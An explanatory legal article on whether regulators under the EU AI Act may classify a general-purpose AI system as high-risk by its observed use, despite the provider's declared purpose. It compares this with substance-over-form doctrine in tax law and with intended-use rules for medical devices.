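# Substance over form in AI regulation: may authorities reclassify an AI system by how it is used?

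## How an AI system gets its risk class

Substance over form in AI regulation is the idea that an authority may classify an AI system by how people use it, even if the company selling it has stated a different purpose. The phrase comes from tax law. It matters for AI because some laws sort AI systems into risk tiers, based largely on their purpose, and attach duties to each tier. The first comprehensive law of this type is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), in force since 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) (the 2026 amending regulation) changed the Act's dates, some of its definitions and the powers of the authorities that enforce it.

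The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as essentially product safety legislation. Legislators treated an AI system much like a toy or a lift, which its maker must make safe before selling it. The maker therefore has to know which rules apply before the product reaches anyone, when there is no use to observe yet. At that point, the product can be classified only by the purpose its maker has in mind.

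### Four tiers

The EU bans the practices in the top tier outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, since 2 December 2026, the generation of intimate images of real people without their consent. The next tier covers high-risk systems, which a company may sell only after meeting a long list of duties. A lighter tier covers systems such as chatbots and image generators, where the main duty is to let people know that they are talking to a machine or looking at artificial content. Systems outside these tiers carry almost no new duties. Providers care so much about whether a system is classed as high-risk because the tiers below carry far fewer duties.

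### Models, systems and the people who answer for them

The Commission's first draft of April 2021 contained no rules on general-purpose models. Smuha recounts that legislators added them after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Act now has two classification schemes. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

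A general-purpose AI model is a component that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The European Union's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* explains that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product built on such a model, such as a chatbot, that can itself serve a variety of purposes.

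Only AI systems can be high-risk, so a general-purpose model cannot be. The most capable models have a stricter class of their own, "systemic risk", which is unrelated to the list of high-risk uses. People who ask whether a general-purpose model can be high-risk usually mean to ask whether a system built on it can be. That question has no simple answer, but the legislators plainly thought such a system could be high-risk, since Article 25, on deployers and others who take over the provider's role, expressly mentions a general-purpose AI system that becomes high-risk.

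The two main parties are the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organization that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A firm is therefore a deployer if its personnel office uses a chatbot, but an employee who asks the same chatbot for a recipe at home is not. One company is often the provider of both the model and the chatbot.

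### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The provider writes all of these, and what it states in them, including the uses it rules out, is the declared purpose. Because promotional materials count, a provider that forbids a use in its terms but promotes it on its website has not clearly ruled that use out. This conflict is relevant to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

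Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense does not require bad faith. If the provider of a chatbot has excluded recruitment, even a conscientious employer misuses it by pasting in forty CVs and asking for the best five.

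Under the wording of the definitions, a use that accords with the intended purpose cannot be misuse. Some uses fall into neither category, because they lie outside the intended purpose but nobody could have foreseen them. A use does not change category by becoming common. If half of all customers use the system in a way the provider has excluded, their use still meets the definition of misuse.

In the high-risk tier, foreseeable misuse matters only after a system has been classified. The provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks that may emerge under foreseeable misuse (Article 9), warn deployers of them (Article 13) and design human oversight with them in mind (Article 14). A provider whose system is not high-risk has no duty under these articles to consider whether people will use it for a high-risk purpose.

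The EU could have written this rule differently, since other rules in the same law do not depend only on a system's declared purpose. Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban on intimate images, added in 2026, applies to providers whose systems are intended to produce such images. It also applies to providers without adequate safeguards whose systems produce them as a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.

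### Two routes to high-risk status, and one way out

Article 6 contains two routes. The product route, in Article 6(1), applies where a provider intends an AI system to be a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or where the system is itself such a product, provided that the product must undergo third-party conformity assessment. These products include lifts and medical devices. In 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its purpose is to protect people or property from harm or to reduce the danger to them, and recital 7 of the amending regulation states that the provider determines that purpose. But the EU kept a second test, which does not depend on the provider's declared purpose. Under the new Article 6(1b), a system counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health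 and safety, even if it was meant only for convenience.

The other route, in Article 6(2), relies on Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas as biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and training; employment; essential services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the justice system and democratic processes. Recruitment systems fall under employment. According to recital 57 of the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, they are classed as high-risk because they may appreciably affect people's career prospects and livelihoods, and may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination against women, older or younger workers, disabled people and others.

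The recitals are not fully consistent about purpose and use. Recital 57 concerns systems "used" in employment, whereas recital 52 classes stand-alone systems "in light of their intended purpose" and adds that they are used in the listed areas. This wording is weak support for a test of actual use, since recitals explain the articles of a law and cannot extend them, and the articles favour intended purpose. Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use to Annex III only for systems that providers intend for one of the eight areas. When considering an addition, it must also take into account how far people have used a system, or are likely to use it, and what harm that use has already caused. Actual use is therefore a factor in deciding what belongs on the list, but Article 6 does not make it a factor in deciding whether a particular system falls under the list.

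Article 6(3) offers a way out for a system that does fall under Annex III but poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must intend the system for at least one of four modest jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving the result of something a person has already completed, such as the tone of a drafted text;
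- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, as when a school checks afterwards whether a teacher strayed from a usual grading pattern;
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make, for example by translating the documents.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. This test depends on what the system does, but it applies only if the system is already within Annex III.

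The provider classifies its own system first, without prior approval from an authority. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) to treat an Annex III system as not high-risk must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, give the document to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amending regulation shortened the registration form but kept these duties. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market, can re-examine the provider's conclusion. As Article 6(4) is worded, however, a provider who thinks that its system falls outside Annex III altogether has nothing to document under that provision and nothing to register.

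### What the status requires, and from when

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training and test data, draw up technical documentation, build in automatic logging, write instructions for deployers, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system. The AI system must undergo a conformity assessment before sale, carry a CE marking and, for most Annex III uses, be entered in the EU database. Many of these duties depend on the system's intended purpose. The provider must choose data and test performance with that purpose in mind, which is easier for a CV-sorting tool than for a chatbot with many possible uses.

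Deployers of high-risk systems have duties too. They must follow the instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign competent people to oversee it. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace, and a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that it does. Under these provisions, a job applicant's right to know that a system is being used therefore depends on the system's class.

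None of these rules apply yet. The EU had planned to start most of them on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were late, so it moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament, only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could last for years if a chatbot is unchanged, but may not last long if its provider keeps rebuilding it.

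### A running example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company sells a general-purpose assistant, built on its own model, to 200,000 business customers in the EU. Its terms exclude recruitment, but 2% of those customers (4,000 employers) use the assistant to rank job applicants. These conversations make up 0.5% of the assistant's traffic.

Ranking applicants accounts for only one in 200 of the provider's conversations, but it could be a much larger share of what the employers do with the assistant. If business customers produced all the traffic and each produced the same amount, it would be a quarter of these 4,000 employers' use (0.5% divided by 2%). Neither percentage measures how many applicants were ranked, and applicants are the people recital 57 is about.

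The assistant is not part of a regulated product, so the provider rules out that route to high-risk status. The provider also concludes that the assistant is not on the Annex III list, because the provider's own materials exclude recruitment. It therefore does not need the exemption in Article 6(3), which would very probably fail anyway, because ranking people by their fitness for a job is profiling. The 4,000 employers are misusing the assistant, and the misuse is foreseeable, since the provider foresaw it and forbade it. A competitor that sells CV-sorting software for recruitment has a high-risk system, even though the software may be built on the same model and an applicant ranked last could not tell which product was used. The European Commission gives such software as an example of a high-risk system.

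Set out step by step, the provider's reasoning is this:

1. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose is a listed use.
2. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its own materials.
3. The provider's materials exclude recruitment.
4. Therefore the assistant is not high-risk, whatever the 4,000 employers do with it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The second premise is the most open to attack, because people can dispute which materials count and how to read them when they conflict. But suppose the exclusion is sincere and the marketing is consistent with it. If an authority still classed the assistant as high-risk because of observed use, against the declared purpose, it would be exercising an override. Does EU law allow this, and if not, should it?

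## Substance over form in tax law

Taxpayers, like providers of AI systems, write many of the documents that determine how the law treats them. For about ninety years, the doctrine of substance over form has allowed tax authorities to look past those documents and tax a transaction for what it is in fact. The doctrine is an exception to the rule, explained in the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*, that taxpayers may generally rely on the detailed tax rules when planning their affairs. Courts have developed several ways to deny a tax benefit even to someone who has followed those rules to the letter.

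### Gregory v. Helvering

The American doctrine began with a dispute over 1,000 shares. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage Corporation, which in turn held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities Corporation. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. United could simply have given her the shares as a dividend, but she would then have owed income tax on their full value. She took a longer route, for which LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering*, a summary of the case, gives the dates:

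1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill Corporation.
2. On 21 September United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares as it wound up.
4. She immediately sold them, for $133,333.33.

Averill existed for six days. The U.S. Supreme Court found in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) that the company did no other business and that nobody intended it to do any.

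Gregory chose this route because of the wording of the Revenue Act of 1928. Under the Act, a reorganisation included a transfer of part of one company's assets to another company, if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Shareholders owed no tax on receiving new shares under a plan of reorganisation. The steps matched this wording, so Gregory reported no dividend, only a capital gain of $76,007.88, which was the sale price less $57,325.45 for the cost of the shares. The top tax rate was also lower on capital gains than on dividends.

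The Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who heads the federal tax service, disregarded the steps involving Averill. According to the Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory*, he taxed Gregory as if United had paid her a dividend in Monitor shares, at their full value. The Board of Tax Appeals ruled for Gregory, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed, and the Supreme Court affirmed the Second Circuit's decision.

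Neither court held her motive against her. Justice Sutherland, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted that taxpayers have a legal right to reduce or avoid their taxes by means the law permits. The Second Circuit held more bluntly, in a passage that *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) quotes, that an elaborate scheme to get rid of income taxes would be "of no consequence" if the statute had been meant to cover what Gregory did. She lost because Congress had given relief only to reorganisations in which companies were rearranging their business, and Averill had no business to rearrange. The Supreme Court called the plan a conveyance "masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

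Lawyers still disagree about how much the Court decided. On a narrow reading, it only gave the word "reorganization" an ordinary statutory interpretation. On a broad reading, it came much closer to overriding the statute, because it recognised a general power to disregard transactions that do nothing except save tax, even where they satisfy every word of the rule.

### Four tools

Courts and tax authorities use at least four tools to tax a transaction by its substance rather than its form. People often confuse them, partly because the same facts can support more than one.

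A sham transaction is one that did not happen as the documents describe. If a company deducts interest on a loan that nobody made, the tax authority only has to prove that the loan is fictitious, without arguing about the purpose of the law. American courts blur the term by also using it for real transactions that serve only to save tax. Gregory's plan was not a sham in the strict sense. The Second Circuit disagreed with the Commissioner on this point, because Averill was a real company and the transfers had taken place.

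In recharacterisation, the tax authority accepts that a transaction took place but changes its legal label. Suppose a parent company "lends" money to its subsidiary with no repayment date, and the subsidiary pays interest only in years when it makes a profit. The authority may treat the money as share capital and the interest as a dividend, which the subsidiary cannot deduct.

Under the step transaction doctrine, courts treat formally separate steps as a single transaction. The U.S. Tax Court's *United States Tax Court Reports* (2025) describe *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), in which a company negotiated the sale of an asset but then, to avoid a large corporate tax, distributed the asset to its two shareholders, who sold it to the same buyer. The Supreme Court treated the sale as one made by the company. To decide whether to combine the steps, courts ask whether the parties had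 bound themselves to complete the later steps, whether they had planned the end result from the start, or whether each step would have been pointless without the others.

Economic substance is the most far-reaching of the four. It lets the authority refuse a tax benefit because the transaction changed nothing except the tax bill, even if the steps are real and correctly labelled and there is no reason to merge them. In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), a man borrowed $4 million from an insurance company at 3.5% interest to buy the same company's savings bonds, which earned 2.5%. He would lose money unless he could deduct the interest. The Supreme Court refused the deduction because he stood to gain nothing of substance beyond it.

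### The two-part test and its penalties

For decades American appeals courts disagreed about how to test for economic substance. Some demanded both a real economic effect and a purpose other than tax, others accepted either, and a third group weighed a range of factors. In 2010 Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code as 26 U.S.C. 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction now has economic substance only if

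- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effects on federal income tax, and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from those effects.

Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, describe the test as conjunctive, so a transaction that fails either part loses the tax benefit. A taxpayer may point to expected profit, but the profit must be substantial compared with the tax saved. According to the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026), Congress included that condition to stop taxpayers from relying on remote chances of profit. For individuals, the test covers only business and income-producing activities.

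The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Hodes and Silva (2026), in *Codified Economic Substance*, call the 40% charge a strict liability penalty, meaning a taxpayer cannot avoid it by showing good-faith reliance on professional advice. The taxpayer must disclose the transaction with the tax return. The Tax Court has ruled that later disclosure does not reduce the penalty (Tax Controversy 360, *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination*, 2025).

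In a hypothetical case, a company that pays tax at 21% pays an adviser $1,000 to move $100,000 through a circle of its own subsidiaries. The money comes back within a week, having earned $200 in interest, and a mismatch in the tax rules gives the company a $100,000 loss to deduct, which would save it $21,000. Apart from tax, the company is $800 poorer and otherwise where it started, and it had no other reason to move the money. The transaction therefore fails both parts of the test. The company owes the $21,000 plus a penalty of $4,200 if it disclosed the scheme or $8,400 if it did not, for a total of $25,200 or $29,400 before interest.

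If the company had instead put the $100,000 into an outside venture with a realistic expected profit of $15,000, it would have a good case on both parts, even if it also wanted the deduction.

### Abuse of rights in EU law

The Court of Justice of the EU developed a similar test, first for farm subsidies. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had exported starch products to Switzerland and claimed the refund that the European Community paid on farm exports. The goods cleared Swiss customs and went straight back into the Community, unaltered and in the same vehicles. The company had met the formal conditions for the refund, but the Court held that it could still lose the money if two things were true. First, the objective circumstances had to show that the purpose of the rules had not been achieved, despite formal compliance. Second, the company had to have intended to obtain the refund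 by artificially creating the conditions for it. Collusion between the exporter and the Swiss buyer could be evidence of that intention.

*Halifax* (2006) extended this test to value added tax (VAT). Halifax, a British bank, wanted to build call centres but could recover less than 5% of the VAT on the building work, because most of its services were exempt. It routed the work through subsidiaries so that, in effect, the group could recover all the VAT. The Court accepted that the subsidiaries had made genuine supplies for VAT purposes, even if their only aim was to save tax. But it held that the group could not deduct the VAT if the arrangement was abusive. An arrangement is abusive if it produces a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules and if objective factors show that its essential aim is that advantage. There is no abuse if the activity has another explanation.

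The remedy is to restore the position that would have existed without the abusive transactions. In *Halifax*, the authority could reclaim the VAT that the group had wrongly deducted, but it had to give credit for any tax that a company had paid only because of the artificial arrangement. The Court regarded repayment as a consequence of finding that the claimant was never entitled to the money, not as a penalty, which would need a clear and unambiguous basis in legislation.

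Restoration alone is a weak deterrent. In the invented example above, the scheme costs the company $800 and saves it $21,000 if nobody notices. If a company that is caught only has to repay the tax, it comes out ahead on average unless the chance of detection exceeds about 96%. A 40% penalty lowers that threshold to about 69%.

*Emsland-Stärke* and *Halifax* both concerned companies that claimed an advantage from EU rules. Under the AI Act, a provider would instead be avoiding a burden, so whether the abuse principle could apply there is a separate question.

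### Transactions that authorities must respect

A tax saving alone does not make a transaction vulnerable to reclassification. In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), banking regulations prevented an Arkansas bank from financing a new headquarters in the ordinary way, so it sold the building to the Frank Lyon company and leased it back. Frank Lyon put in $500,000 of its own money, took on a mortgage of more than $7 million and claimed the owner's tax deductions. The government argued that the bank was the true owner. The Supreme Court sided with Frank Lyon because the deal involved several independent parties, had a business and regulatory reason, and left the company with a real debt.

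Taxpayers have a harder time than the government when they argue that substance should override their own paperwork. In *Commissioner v. Danielson* (1967), the owners of a loan company had sold their shares under contracts that assigned part of the price to a promise not to compete with the buyer. Payment for such a promise is ordinary income, but the sellers reported the whole price as capital gain. The Third Circuit held them to their contracts. Under its rule, a taxpayer can escape the tax consequences of an agreement only with the kind of proof that would undo it between the parties, such as mistake, fraud or duress. Some other courts are less strict and accept "strong proof" that the contract did not reflect the real bargain. One reason to treat taxpayers more strictly than the government is that they chose the form. The buyer may also have claimed deductions based on the same contract,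 so if the sellers could disown it, the government might lose tax from both.

Britain limits its tax authority through the general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013. The rule applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose, but only if they are abusive, meaning that entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax rules. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The taxpayer wins if informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the arrangement is reasonable, even if the court itself considers it unreasonable. The Act directs the court to consider whether the result fits the policy of the tax rules, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer was exploiting a shortcoming in the rules.

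### When the doctrine is "relevant"

American courts are now arguing over the word "relevant" in section 7701(o). The section applies only to a transaction to which the economic substance doctrine "is relevant", and Congress told the courts to decide relevance as if it had never enacted the section, which leaves them with little guidance. Judge Allison Eid of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no decision from before 2010 that used the word "relevant" in deciding whether to apply the doctrine.

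The U.S. Tax Court took up the question on 12 November 2025 in *Patel v. Commissioner*. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, had set up two "microcaptives", small insurance companies that insured his businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums they paid, and a special rule let the insurers avoid tax on their premium income up to an annual limit. According to the court, the businesses paid the microcaptives just over $4.5 million in premiums over the years in dispute. They also kept commercial policies for many of the same risks, paying between about $68,000 and $106,000 a year for them. Patel's assistant had asked by email "what the max is that we can pay into the captive".

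All the judges who took part agreed that a court must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two-part test. If failing the test were enough to make the doctrine relevant, they reasoned, the word "relevant" would be redundant. They found that courts had previously applied the doctrine to insurance arrangements, including captive insurers, and held that it was relevant to Patel's. He and his wife lost, and they owed the 40% penalty for two of the years. They appealed to the Fifth Circuit on 18 March 2026, according to the U.S. Tax Court's *Report on Tax Court Cases on Appeal in Courts of Appeal* (2026).

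The Tenth Circuit took a different approach in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, decided on 21 April 2026, with far more money at stake. Congress had rewritten the taxation of foreign profits in 2017 but left a gap, because certain taxes applied only if a foreign subsidiary had an American shareholder on the last day of the year. The telecommunications company Liberty Global designed a four-step plan to use the gap, code-named Project Soy, and carried it out in four days. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, an affiliate sold the subsidiary to Liberty Global's British parent company before the year ended. Liberty Global could then treat its $2.4 billion gain as a dividend, deduct all of it and claim a refund of nearly $110 million.

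Liberty Global conceded that the first three steps failed both parts of the test. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because the plan complied with the tax code and consisted of ordinary business choices. The court disagreed by two votes to one, holding that the doctrine is relevant whenever taxpayers use the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". The court also looked at the plan as a whole, because otherwise advisers could protect any scheme by including a few ordinary transactions in it.

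Judge Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine is relevant only where the wording of a tax rule refers to economic reality or to the taxpayer's motive, and was never a "free-floating override". On her reading, *Gregory* depended on the word "reorganization" and *Knetsch* on the word "indebtedness". She sees no substance to look for in purely formal rules, such as those that let a business choose its tax classification. She also cites *Cottage Savings Association v. Commissioner* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed a deduction for losses that a savings institution had generated on purpose, because the losses were real.

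Eid is right that "relevant" must add something to the two-part test. But the majority's reading still gives the word some effect, because it protects tax-motivated transactions that Congress meant to encourage, such as the transfer of clean-energy tax credits. The weakness of that reading is that a court must work out what Congress intended, sometimes for a combination of rules that Congress never considered. Eid's rule would be more predictable but also easier to get around, since an adviser could build a scheme entirely out of formal choices.

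Liberty Global asked the court to rehear the case, and business groups supported the request. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026) complained that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had refused to set guidelines on when it would invoke the doctrine and was regulating by litigation. In another case, *Harty*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) argued that without clear limits on when the doctrine is relevant, taxpayers lack fair notice and courts take over the role of Congress. On 17 August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global*, although three of the twelve participating judges favoured a rehearing.

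The courts in *Patel* and *Liberty Global* explained relevance differently, although the government won both cases. The difference may matter little in familiar schemes. In *Kadau*, a microcaptive case that the Tax Court decided in May 2026, the taxpayers conceded relevance, and Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports penalties of 40% of the unpaid tax. The difference will matter more when a company finds a new gap, because there will be no earlier cases to survey.

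### The elements of such a power

American, EU and British law differ in detail, but each has to settle the same five issues, and so would any override for AI systems.

- The facts come first: what the parties did, and who has to prove it. In *Patel* the IRS accepted that it had to prove the lack of economic substance. British law places the burden of proof on the tax authority.
- The authority must identify the purpose of the rule before it can claim that someone has defeated it. Liberty Global made this easy, because on appeal it never argued that Congress had intended the deduction to work as Project Soy used it.
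- Motive carries different weight in different places. An essential aim of gaining the advantage is necessary in *Halifax*, whereas in Britain it is enough to begin with that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes. Courts infer motive from outward evidence, such as the emails in *Patel* or goods that come straight back over the border.
- The remedy should remove the artificial part and leave the rest. In *Liberty Global* the courts disregarded three steps, let the sale stand and taxed the gain. Penalties are a further choice for the legislature, and Britain added one of 60% of the tax advantage in 2016.
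- Safeguards control who may use the power and how. Britain's tax authority must generally put a case to an independent advisory panel before it acts, and courts must take the panel's opinion into account, although it does not bind them.

Safeguards can decide a case. For one of the years in *Patel*, the IRS lost its economic substance penalty because the official who proposed it had not obtained a supervisor's approval in the way the law requires. An authority can also loosen the safeguards it sets for itself. Hodes and Silva report that in 2022 the IRS relaxed its internal procedures for invoking the economic substance doctrine. According to Hani and Tebbs, the IRS has since raised the doctrine in several high-profile disputes, including some in which taxpayers were challenging the validity of its regulations.

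## Stated purpose and objective intent in medicines and medical devices

Health regulators face a question similar to the one in the AI Act. In the United States and the EU, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so a maker can avoid years of testing by declaring a harmless purpose.

American law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or intended to affect the structure or functions of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads "intended" as objective intent, meaning the purpose an outsider can infer from all of the maker's conduct, not only from its label. Evidence under 21 CFR 801.4 includes the maker's expressions, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. If a company labels a lamp "decorative" but sells it mainly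 to skin clinics, with a chart of exposure times for psoriasis, the FDA can treat the lamp as a device without finding out what the company's managers privately wanted.

Courts in tax cases infer motive from outward evidence in much the same way. But a tax authority that alleges abuse must also show that the taxpayer defeated the purpose of a rule. The FDA does not have to allege avoidance, because it is only deciding what the product is for.

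### What a company knows about off-label use

Off-label use is use for a purpose that the regulator has not approved. American doctors may prescribe approved drugs off-label, and often do. For decades, the FDA's regulation required that if a manufacturer knew, or had facts that would give it notice, that people would use its product for purposes other than those it offered, it had to provide adequate labelling for those uses. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* quotes this requirement as it still stood in April 2021. Read literally, it came close to a rule of observed use, since a manufacturer could acquire a duty merely by noticing how other people used its product.

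The FDA proposed to delete the sentence in 2015, but in January 2017 it issued a revised rule instead. Drug and biotechnology companies asked it to delete the sentence as first proposed. According to RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Long-Awaited Intended Use Rule*, the agency delayed the 2017 rule twice and then, in March 2018, indefinitely. It then proposed a new rule, *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2020), and published the final rule of the same name on 2 August 2021.

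The industry's objection, which Outsourced Pharma (2021) quotes from the 2020 proposal, was that mere knowledge could make it unlawful to sell an approved product. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The FDA approves a drug for one disease, and doctors also prescribe it for another.
2. The company learns of this, perhaps from its own sales figures.
3. It must now provide labelling for the second disease.
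4. It cannot do so lawfully until the FDA approves the new use.
5. Until then, every sale of the drug breaks the law, including sales to patients with the first disease.

The company would have done nothing except learn what independent doctors were doing. A rule like this also gives companies a reason to avoid learning this.

The FDA accepted the objection. Under the final text, quoted in Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market* (2022), the agency will not regard a company as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use the product that way.

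The protection covers only a company's knowledge that health care providers are putting an FDA-authorised product to a new use, so a company that sells an unauthorised gadget to consumers cannot rely on it. Even where the protection applies, the FDA can still treat that knowledge as evidence alongside promotional claims, the product's design or the way the company sells it. The law firm Sidley complained in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) that the FDA had promised clarity and delivered less of it. The complaint is fair, because the word "solely" leaves unclear how much additional evidence would be enough.

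### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

In 2025 the FDA applied objective intent to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands. WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights feature gave users a daily estimate of their systolic and diastolic pressure. The company had no authorisation for the feature and told the FDA that it needed none. It said the feature was not for diagnosis, and it relied on an exemption for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

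The FDA rejected both arguments in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July, reasoning mainly that a blood-pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the seller says about it. The feature's design supported this view, as it showed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. So did WHOOP's statements, including a promise of "medical-grade" insights. The FDA had also cleared other blood-pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosing hypertension.

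The FDA concluded that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the feature's design. As proof that the disclaimers did not work, it cited evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, but it did not say how many. This observed use supported the FDA's main argument, which would stand without it.

Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that WHOOP had refused to switch the feature off. The FDA then changed its enforcement policy. Its guidance *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, lists blood pressure among the measurements that a wellness product may display without meeting the device requirements. The sensor must be non-invasive and pose no safety risk that needs specific regulatory controls. The maker must not intend the product to diagnose or manage disease or to replace an authorised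 device. The product must not guide clinical action, and the maker must have validated any values that resemble clinical ones. One of the FDA's examples is a wrist-worn wearable that estimates blood pressure with a light sensor.

In the warning letter, the FDA said that estimating blood pressure was not a low-risk function, because a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension and delay treatment. Under the new guidance, the same kind of estimate can be low risk. But a product still loses the benefit of the policy if its advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or if the maker claims that it is "medical grade". These conditions depend on what the maker says and builds, not on how many customers with hypertension rely on the readings.

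On 17 June 2026 the FDA ended the dispute with its *Closeout Letter* (2026), citing the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling. The FDA committed to not enforcing the device rules against the modified feature, but it did not find that this version fell outside the definition of a device, and it did not retract its view of the original.

### Why the maker's purpose carries more weight in the EU

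EU medical device law starts from a narrower set of evidence. Directive 93/42, the older law, defined intended purpose by what the manufacturer stated on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. The current Medical Devices Regulation keeps that approach, and the AI Act's definition of intended purpose closely resembles it.

The leading case is *Brain Products* (C-219/11), decided in 2012. The Dutch company BioSemi sold researchers in cognitive science a system called ActiveTwo, which records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. BioSemi stated that the system was not for diagnosing or treating disease, and it had no CE marking. A competitor, Brain Products, sold similar, certified equipment for clinical use and argued that ActiveTwo needed certification too, because people could use it for diagnosis. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a product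 does not need certification if its maker did not conceive it for medical purposes, according to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012).

The case then returned to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), which held in *Messgerät II* (2013) that a maker's exclusion of medical use must be sufficiently clear to the intended buyers and must not be arbitrary. The court found no sign that the stated purpose was scientifically untenable or contradictory. It added that a maker may restrict a product to non-medical use even if the product could objectively also serve a medical one, particularly where a non-medical use is easy to imagine.

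The facts were unusually favorable to BioSemi. Its buyers were scientists who understood the restriction, and ActiveTwo was not suitable for diagnosis as sold. A buyer would have had to install a conversion program and add diagnostic software from other companies. The German judges therefore did not have to decide how to treat a product that can diagnose without these additions. The Court of Justice also left open whether a product whose nature shows it to be solely for medical use is a device even if its maker does not describe it as one. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had suggested that it is, but the Court did not take up the suggestion.

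Five years later, in *Snitem* (C-329/16), Philips France and a trade association argued that some software that helps doctors prescribe drugs was already a medical device. France required a separate certification for such software, whereas a medical device with a CE marking may circulate freely. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* held that the purpose defined by the manufacturer must be specifically medical, and that use in a medical context is not enough. It relied on a recital under which general-purpose software does not become a device when people use it in a healthcare setting.

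In *Snitem*, the Court found that software has a medical purpose if it checks a patient's data against the drugs a doctor is considering to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses, but not if it only stores records or names the generic version of a drug. If a product combines medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the CE marking. The judges inferred the purpose largely from what the software did, but the case involved no disclaimer, so it is weak authority for overriding one.

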